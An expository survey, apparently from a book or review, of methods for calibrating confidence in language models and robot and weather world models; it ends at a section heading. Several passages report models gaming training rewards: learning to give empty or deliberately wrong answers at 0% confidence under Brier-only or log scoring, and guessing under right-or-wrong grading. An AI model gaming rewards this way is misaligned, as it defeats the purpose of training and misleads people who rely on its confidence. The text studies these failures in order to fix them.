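A predictor can look calibrated because it is too confident about some cases and not confident enough about others. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found this in a predictor of whether answers by the open-weight model Qwen3-8B were correct, even after correcting the predictor topic by topic. On computer-security questions where it gave the answer a 70% to 80% chance of being correct, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. The predictor gave about 76% both to answers where Qwen3's written reasoning had considered several plausible options and to the rest, but 50.0% of the first group were correct, compared with 90.6% of the second.

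Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list:

P(Y = 1 | stated p, case belongs to group g) = p, for every p and every g.

The groups can overlap, so one answer may count under "medicine", "long question" and "reasoning expressed doubt". A standard algorithm finds the combination of group and stated probability that contributes most to the squared error. This contribution is the combination's share of all cases times the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency of correct answers. The algorithm replaces the stated probability with the observed frequency, then searches again, because a repair in one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. It stops when every group's error is below a set limit. Each repair lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly the contribution used to rank it.

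In the computer-security example, the algorithm would move one group to about 50% and the other to about 91%. Group membership is new information, so this changes the ranking, which temperature scaling could not do. Compared with topic groups alone, adding groups based on the written reasoning lowered the Brier score on new questions by 4.5% to 15.0% across four question sets. This works as long as the reasoning differs, on average, between right and wrong answers, even if it isn't a faithful explanation.

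The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, which someone has to specify in advance. Each group needs enough labelled cases to estimate the model's accuracy on it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a probability, and controls how often the set contains the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that works with any model. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it goes like this:

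1. Score each calibration case by how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, score every possible answer in the same way.
4. Put every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff into the set.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. When a model assigns four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. When it assigns 0.95 to one option, the set contains only that option.

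To prove the guarantee, we add the score of the new case's true answer to the 99 others, making 100. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the rest, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places from smallest to largest. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the truth with probability at least 90%. For n calibration cases and an error rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

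The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this. The argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible model, though its sets may include almost every answer.

The 90% is an average over cases, so the guarantee can hold even when the method always fails for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with prediction sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run success rate varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 1,000 cases, it usually falls between 88% and 92%.

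### Removing claims from free text

Nobody can list every possible biography of a person, so a conformal set of biographies isn't practical. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) controls the error rate by deleting claims. The method splits each reply into separate claims and scores each one, for instance by counting how many of five other sampled replies also contain it. For each calibration reply, it finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the highest-scoring false claim in a biography appeared in two of the five samples, only claims that appeared in three or more can stay. The method then chooses a threshold that is high enough for the required share of calibration replies, using the same rule as for the 99 scores. For a target of 80%, at least 80% of new replies will contain no false claim after the deletions, given exchangeability.

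Only about 25% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Deleting about half the claims raised this to about 80%. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the procedure removed a birth date and three award nominations but kept the claims about his career at a newspaper. The evidence is limited, since Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 replies for each type of question. When they repeatedly split these into halves for calibration and testing, the share of fully correct replies had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

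An empty reply contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A system that deleted everything from a random 80% of replies and nothing from the rest would meet the 80% target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that had reference documents to answer from, and found that strict targets often left empty or uninformative replies. They recommend also reporting how many replies keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. Deletion is especially damaging when claims depend on each other, as the steps of a calculation do. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) therefore steers sampling toward whole replies that score well, with the option of abstaining, and retains more useful content at the same target.

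An operator can also keep every claim and attach a corrected probability to each. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, all old by 2026 standards. For GPT-4o on trivia questions, the claim-level method had an ECE of 0.006, against 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole replies. But its Brier score was worse, 0.208 against 0.165, so its probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect statements less well.

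On questions built around misconceptions and false premises, the ECE of the claim-level method rose to 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. GPT-4o made false claims fluently and with high confidence in each, so splitting a reply into claims didn't expose the error. These scores aren't fully comparable with the trivia scores, because they used GPT-4o's own assessment of its claims, while the trivia scores used agreement among samples. Having a second model cross-examine the answers gave an ECE of 0.112, only slightly better than temperature scaling.

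### When to abstain

Whether a system should answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W, and abstaining costs A, perhaps because a person then has to handle the case. If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − p)W < A, which means

p > 1 − A/W.

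If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human review, the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 90%. It should always answer if a wrong answer costs no more than the review.

The rule requires accurate probabilities near the threshold. If an uncorrected model reports just over 0.90 on questions it gets right 75% of the time, it will answer them with an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 each, compared with a loss of 1 for a review.

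Many operators set a target accuracy instead. Luo and colleagues pick the lowest confidence threshold at which the answered validation questions reach 75% accuracy, then report coverage, the share of questions the system still answers. This works even when confidence is badly calibrated, as long as right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. However, because the target applies to the average, a system can meet it while giving some answers that are worse than abstaining. Suppose half the answers are right 95% of the time and the other half 55%. Answering everything meets a 75% target, but if the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 and the penalty for abstaining is 1, each answer in the weaker half has an average penalty of 1.8.

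A system can also reach high accuracy on the cases it answers by answering very few. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) used frontier models to predict the outcomes of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases. After recalibration and a conformal rule for passing cases to people, the system was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided alone, and its unreviewed errors were 0.5% of all cases. These figures imply that it decided only about one case in six alone.

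### When the cases change

Every method above assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. A correction fitted to one kind of question can worsen calibration on another. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A temperature fitted to hard questions will be above 1, so on easy questions it will lower confidence that was already too low.

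Calibration also varies by language. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language. A temperature fitted in English would therefore do little for people using Llama 3 in other languages. Reading confidence from intermediate layers, chosen separately for each language, improved calibration, and adding temperature scaling improved it further.

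A change in writing style alone can break a model's calibration. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, had three small open-weight models judge whether news articles were real or fake, then gave them the same articles rewritten in the style of other publications. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, but the models stayed confident, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On one of the three collections of articles, Llama 3 had been almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.016, but rewriting raised it by 0.32. In a separate comparison, sensational and emotional rewrites did nearly all the damage, while neutral ones did little. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites in that comparison, so sensational prose by other writers might have a weaker effect.

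The operator can also cause the shift. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same but changed the sampling temperature or stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to save money. In tests of eight small models, these changes altered the distribution of scores enough that the original calibration overstated the deployed model's reliability.

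A change in who uses a system can break the guarantee even if the model and each group's questions stay the same. In Angelopoulos and Bates's example, the sets always contained the correct answer for group A and never for group B. If group B grows from 10% of users to half, the success rate falls from 90% to 50%. Using a separate cutoff for each group would make the success rate at least 90% in both, whatever the mix of users. To do this, the operator must know which group each user belongs to and have labelled cases from both groups.

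## Training a model to state how sure it is

Training a model to report its confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones that previously received the same confidence, which rescaling the confidences can't do. Developers who use reinforcement learning already score the model's replies, and they can make the stated confidence part of the score. The most common score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of confidence.

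### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and gets one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely when it scores higher than the model's other replies to the same question, so it can reinforce a lucky guess but never an abstention. A wrong answer also gets the same reward whether the model states 99% confidence or 10%.

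Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to both pre-training and the training that follows it. In pre-training, the model learns to state birthdays about as often as its training text does. It sees famous birthdays many times but others only once, and it can't work out a birthday from a name because no pattern connects them. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data contain no errors.

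This result assumes that the base model is calibrated in a weak sense, which concerns the probabilities it gives to texts. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its text would not resemble the training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that a model that never hallucinates must have miscalibrated probabilities for text. Such a model could still state well-calibrated confidences in its answers.

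Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but popular benchmarks discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the Kalai paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher.

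### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). This scoring makes the threshold in the earlier rule for abstaining exactly t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. Rescored with a penalty of 1, o4-mini's SimpleQA results would average −0.51 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would average −0.04.

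Exams have long penalised wrong answers, but tests of language models have seldom told the model what the penalty is. Stating the penalty in the instructions sets a threshold for how likely an answer should be to be right before the model gives it. An auditor can repeat the test at several thresholds and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds each one. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testing it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

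Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 for wrong answers improved all their scores, and raised Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, the models did not adjust enough, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

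The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score under a stated penalty of 1 from 0.46 to 0.55. A company that chose models by accuracy would reject the change, though the experiment didn't test whether companies choose this way.

A confidence target shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t, so a developer who wants the model to report a probability has to score the probability itself. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31, slightly better than the 0.37 from the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

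### A reward for honest numbers

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

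p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p². The expected reward is then 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model also does best by choosing the likelier answer. If it claims to be certain of the 60% answer, its expected reward falls to 0.20.

The Brier penalty alone would not work. An answer given with an honest 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average, and one with an honest 30% would score −0.21, but a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0. Adding a reward for correctness fixes this only if the reward is large enough. If a right answer earned only half a point,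 an answer with probability p of being right would have an expected reward of p² − p/2. That is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, so the model would still score better with a certainly wrong answer.

RLCR turns out to be closely related to the confidence targets. Suppose that a test draws the target t at random between 0 and 1, gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Its average score over all the targets is

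cq + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ + ½[c − (q − c)²].

The expression in square brackets is the RLCR reward, so training with RLCR gives the model the same incentives as testing it at every possible target.

### Why the log score can fail

The log score is also strictly proper, but replacing the Brier penalty with it can encourage wrong answers. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

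At p = 0.5 the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets 0. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 would limit the problem to cases where that chance is below about 2%, but no finite reward removes it.

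Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with 0% confidence. When trained with the Brier version, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. With the log version, it learned to answer −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

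The log version did not collapse on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. One likely reason is that the instructions for the guessing game described the invalid answer, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover the trick by itself.

### What the training achieved

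In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained another copy with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and tested both on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and maths.

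| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Outside accuracy | Outside ECE | Outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

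RLCR and ordinary training differ in HotpotQA accuracy by well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for each figure. The AUROC figures matter more for anyone deciding which answers to check. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was 90% to 100% almost every time, so its AUROC was 0.50 and rescaling the confidence scores could not have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

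On HotpotQA, a simpler method might have done as well as RLCR. The average probability that the ordinarily trained model gave to its answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Its ECE was 0.36, but temperature scaling might have removed much of that error. RLCR's advantage is clearer on questions from outside HotpotQA, where token probability had an AUROC of only 0.60.

The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets. The ordinarily trained model still had ECEs of 0.34 and 0.39 when they asked it to write an analysis. These results don't show whether the reasons in the analysis determine the confidence the model states.

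An outside ECE of 0.21 means that the stated confidence differs from the actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and a user can't tell whether it is too high or too low. RLCR was far too confident on the obscure facts of SimpleQA (accuracy 12.1%, ECE 0.34) and not nearly confident enough on CommonsenseQA (accuracy 91.3%, ECE 0.30). If the calibration errors within each set were all in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. Until users have tested the model on their own kind of question, its stated confidence is more useful for deciding which answers to check first than as a probability.

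The derivation of RLCR shows what a model would do if it earned the highest possible reward, but not that training will produce such a model or that the model will stay calibrated on new kinds of question. When Damani and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B, the HotpotQA ECE was 0.23, compared with 0.36 under ordinary training and 0.03 for RLCR with Qwen2.5-7B. Evidence that a model is calibrated therefore has to come from testing it on questions that it did not see in training and that resemble the ones its users will ask, rather than from the fact that its developer used a calibration reward.

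### Rewarding agreement, reasoning or useful text

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with RLCR stated different confidences for replies that gave the same answer. Their method calculates confidence from how much the model's replies agree, so the model doesn't have to state a number. During training, the model writes eight replies to each question. A right reply earns more reward when the others agree with it, and a wrong reply earns more when they disagree. After training, the user samples several replies and calculates confidence as e^(−H), where H is the replies' semantic entropy. The ten replies about Australia's capital, with an entropy of 0.80, would give a confidence of 45%.

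This gave Llama an average ECE of 0.108 and an AUROC of 0.83 across four sets of questions, compared with 0.163 and 0.70 for RLCR. However, the reward can favor wrong replies, because agreement counts for more than correctness by the end of training. Suppose it counts 1.5 times as much, and one of the eight replies is right while the other seven give different wrong answers. The right reply gets 1 point for being correct and nothing for agreement, while each wrong reply gets 1.5 points for disagreeing with the rest. This may partly explain why Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% with the ordinary reward.

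Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is based on the squared difference between the two confidences, and if it is wrong, on the square of the confidence in the reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths, its ECE on other kinds of question was 0.16 with this method and 0.20 with RLCR.

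The extra penalties reward a model for understating its confidence. If both have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40%. Understating confidence can improve the ECE of an overconfident model without helping it recognise its mistakes. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.54 on those outside questions.

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a number after each would make it tiresome to read. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) describes a way to reward a model for writing text that helps its reader make good forecasts. The model writes a passage that includes phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", a second model uses the passage to assign probabilities to answers to related questions, and the reward depends on how good those probabilities are. A version of Llama 2 7B trained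 this way led to better-calibrated forecasts than versions trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy. The training rewards wording that works for the second model, but people may understand the same phrases differently.

### Starting from a narrow range of confidences

A model can learn a behaviour from rewards only if it sometimes produces that behaviour already. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to maths questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

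In a simplified model of the training, the push toward any one confidence value is

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives its confidence as 95% in 99 of every 100 replies and as 30% in the other one. Under the Brier penalty, the push toward 30% is 0.004. If the model started out giving each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

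When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. When Lee and Lee used the same model and method on other maths questions, training raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.76. A narrow starting range evidently makes learning harder but does not always prevent it.

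Wang and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is 60%, the same as the success rate. The fine-tuning uses equal numbers of replies at each target. The model learns reasoning only from the right replies, but learns confidence from all of them. Wang and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

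Uncertainty distillation, which Hager and colleagues described in 2025, also uses measured success rates, but without reinforcement learning. The developer samples many answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and uses questions with known answers to convert each group's share of the samples into a probability of being right. The developer then fine-tunes the model to state that probability in a single reply, so the user doesn't have to sample repeatedly.

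Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before training it with RLCR on maths. This lowered its ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21.

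Success rates also go out of date. A model might answer a question correctly in 30 of 50 attempts before reinforcement learning and in 45 of 50 afterwards. If its stated confidence is still 60%, it will be underconfident.

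## Getting reliable uncertainty from learned world models

A learned world model predicts the next state of the world from the current state s and an action a:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

For a robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, or a camera image. The network learns f from recordings of what the robot did and what happened next. To predict further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next starting state. The resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout. A robot can plan by trying many action sequences in rollouts, carrying out the first action of the best one, observing the result and planning again. Planning this way requires an estimate of how reliable the twentieth prediction is as well as the first, and errors in the first nineteen carry over into the twentieth.

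### How a small error grows

Suppose that a model predicts a block's next position to within 1 mm when it starts from the true position. In a rollout it starts from a slightly wrong position, and the step can enlarge or shrink that mistake. If L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference in starting position, the error e satisfies

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L × eₜ + 1 mm.

With L = 1.2, the error can reach 1 mm after one step, 2.2 mm after two and 3.64 mm after three.

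| Largest possible error after | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 steps | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 steps | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that when errors can multiply by a factor L above 1 at each step, a one-step error ε grows roughly like εLᴴ/(L − 1) over H steps. L is low for a block sliding to the bottom of a bowl and high for a block balanced on its edge. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found on simulated and real data that a system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of long-range errors more than the choice of data or model did. Engineers have several ways to reduce these errors, but according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, none eliminates them.

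The table gives worst cases, and in practice some errors cancel. If L = 1 and each step adds an independent random error of about 1 mm, the typical error after 20 steps is √20 mm, or about 4.5 mm. If the model instead puts the block 1 mm too far left at every step, the errors add up to 20 mm. So, as with an agent's steps, a rollout can be calibrated at each step without being calibrated as a whole.

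Planning makes this worse because the planner picks the action sequence with the best predicted result, and among thousands of candidates, that sequence is often one whose result the model overestimates.

### Scores for quantities

The Brier score and ECE apply to events that either happen or don't. For a quantity such as position or temperature, the forecast needs to be a distribution over possible values. This distribution often comes as an ensemble, which is a set of separate forecasts like the 52 simulations behind the rain forecasts for Niamey.

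Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. A 90% interval should contain 90% of outcomes. If the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), 68% of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation, or sigma, of the mean and 95% within two. Coverage can be perfect even when the intervals are too wide to be useful.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also rewards narrow forecasts. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and y is the outcome, then

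CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the integrand is the Brier penalty for the event "at most z", so the CRPS adds up Brier penalties over every possible threshold. Lower is better, and the score is strictly proper for a single quantity. For an ensemble x₁, …, x_N it equals

average of |xₙ − y| − ½ × average of |xₙ − xₘ|.

Suppose three forecasts give 18, 20 and 22 °C and the temperature turns out to be 21 °C. The forecasts' average absolute error is 1.67 °C, and half the average absolute difference between forecasts, taken over all nine ordered pairs, is 0.89 °C. The CRPS is the first number minus the second, or 0.78 °C. A single forecast of 20 °C would have a CRPS equal to its absolute error, 1 °C.

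The spread-to-error ratio compares how far the members of an ensemble lie from each other with how far their mean lies from the truth. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) defines it as the square root of the ratio of the average ensemble variance to the mean squared error of the ensemble mean, after a correction for ensemble size. A value below 1 usually means overconfidence. At 0.43, a nominal 90% interval would contain the truth only about 52% of the time if the errors were normal and unbiased. A value of 1 doesn't show that the forecasts are informative, since temperatures drawn at random from past years would also get about 1. It can also result from too much spread in some places and too little in others.

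### Networks that output a distribution

The simplest way to get uncertainty from a world model is to have the network output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each part of the next state. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained such networks with the log score. For one variable, the penalty depends on

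(μ − s)²/σ² + ln σ².

The loss penalizes a small variance when the error is large, and its logarithm term penalizes a variance that is larger than needed. The loss is lowest on average when the variance equals the expected squared error, so the network learns how unpredictable each situation was in the recordings, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Chua and colleagues point out that the variance takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the recordings, and it may be tiny where the model had the least training data.

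The software can also fail to work as described. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a published robot world model and had to examine the code to find that the loss was lowest at a variance of zero, which rewarded the network for reporting certainty.

### Ensembles and shared blind spots

Chua and colleagues' system, PETS, also estimates epistemic uncertainty by training five networks, each on its own random resample of the recordings. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarcer. Suppose they predict that a block will stop at 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12 cm, each with a variance of 1 cm². The average of these variances, 1 cm², is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the five mean predictions, 0.8 cm², is the epistemic part, for a total of 1.8 cm².

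In one version of PETS, each simulated trajectory uses the same network throughout. The true dynamics don't change from step to step, so a network that is wrong about them will repeat its mistake, like the model that always puts the block too far left. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed 1/8 as much experience as one leading method without a world model and 1/125 as much as another. This is good evidence that the uncertainty helped the robot learn, but not that it was calibrated.

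Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error that they all make. If all five were trained on data from the operator who pushed only blocks that felt firmly placed, they would all predict that pushing is safe. Fifty networks would make the same prediction, because resampling the data can't add pushes that nobody recorded.

Sharing parts of the network creates more blind spots. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies robot world models that put a small predictor on top of a fixed image encoder, with ensemble members that differ only in initial weights and training data order. If the encoder gives a firm stack and a wobbly one the same code, every predictor starts from the same wrong information. The paper also cites a finding that rollouts from recurrent world models tended to drift back toward familiar states, where disagreement shrank even as the rollouts moved further from the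 truth. When those states also had high reward, the model overestimated how well its plans would turn out.

Disagreement can still be useful for ranking rollouts by error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, it predicted which rollouts had large errors better than the number of steps ahead did, but its size was wrong at every horizon, including a single step. Disagreement tracked accumulated error only when each network ran its own rollout, not when all of them were fed the ensemble's mean prediction at every step. The evidence is thin because the held-out data were four trajectories from two episodes. A method with no real advantage would win on all four by chance one time in 16.

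### Recalibrating the predictions

If disagreement ranks errors well but has the wrong scale, recalibration can fix the scale. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) set aside some recorded transitions and counted how often the true value fell below each predicted quantile. If it falls below the model's 90% quantile only 75% of the time, the correction treats that point as the 75% quantile and moves the 90% quantile higher. The agent refits the correction whenever it collects new data. On the half-cheetah task, this method reached the best performance known at the time with 50% fewer samples than PETS.

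Malik and colleagues also prove that, in worlds with discrete states, a calibrated model gives the right expected reward for a fixed way of acting. The guarantee holds on average over the situations in which the model is calibrated, and a planner that chooses new actions moves outside those situations. Recalibration can't show when this has happened, because it corrects the total uncertainty without separating chance from ignorance.

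The rescaling also has to match the length of the rollout, so *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* recommends a separate one for each horizon. On the published model, this restored one-sigma coverage but not two-sigma coverage, so the intervals still misstated the frequency of large errors, which matter most for safety. The evidence was mixed on episodes the model had never seen.

### Simulators that sample possible futures

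A single bell curve poorly represents a future with several distinct outcomes. If a block may fall left or right, the curve's mean lies in the middle, where the block never lands. Latent-variable simulators avoid this by taking random numbers as an extra input, so each run gives a different future. The spread of these futures reflects the randomness the network has learned, and the simulator is overconfident when they are too similar. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports that the spread of a 16-member rain forecast was about 0.43 times its error at every lead time.

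The training objective affects calibration a good deal. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast in several steps, with a version trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS version was better calibrated overall, but the diffusion model produced sharper and more coherent storms, which also matters to forecasters looking for dangerous ones.

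Estimating uncertainty by running a video model many times takes a lot of computation, because the model may have billions of weights. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do it in one run. An encoder compresses the images into a list of numbers called a latent state, the video model predicts new latent states, and a decoder turns each one back into an image. A second network takes the video model's internal activity as input and estimates, for each small part of a predicted latent state, the probability that the error is below a chosen limit. The researchers train this second network with proper scoring rules on recordings of robot arms.

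All three versions had low calibration error on test videos from the same collection. But most parts of the videos had small errors, so nearly constant high confidence could also have produced low calibration error. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.373 for a version with one fixed limit and −0.172 for a version that lets the user choose the limit. Both correlations are negative, as they should be, but fairly weak. The third version, which sorted errors into ranges, gave higher confidence where errors were larger, though this pattern disappeared when the researchers left out the largest error ranges.

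The example images are more encouraging. In one video, the model generated a green object that didn't exist inside the robot's gripper, and the uncertainty map marked it in red. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs on a real robot in a toy kitchen with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments to the gripper. Their examples show high uncertainty around a toy skeleton and rising uncertainty under strange lighting. The theoretical guarantee holds only for situations like the training data, so it doesn't cover these cases. The model may also lose information about which areas were uncertain when its input includes only a short history.

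### Why weather is the best-tested case

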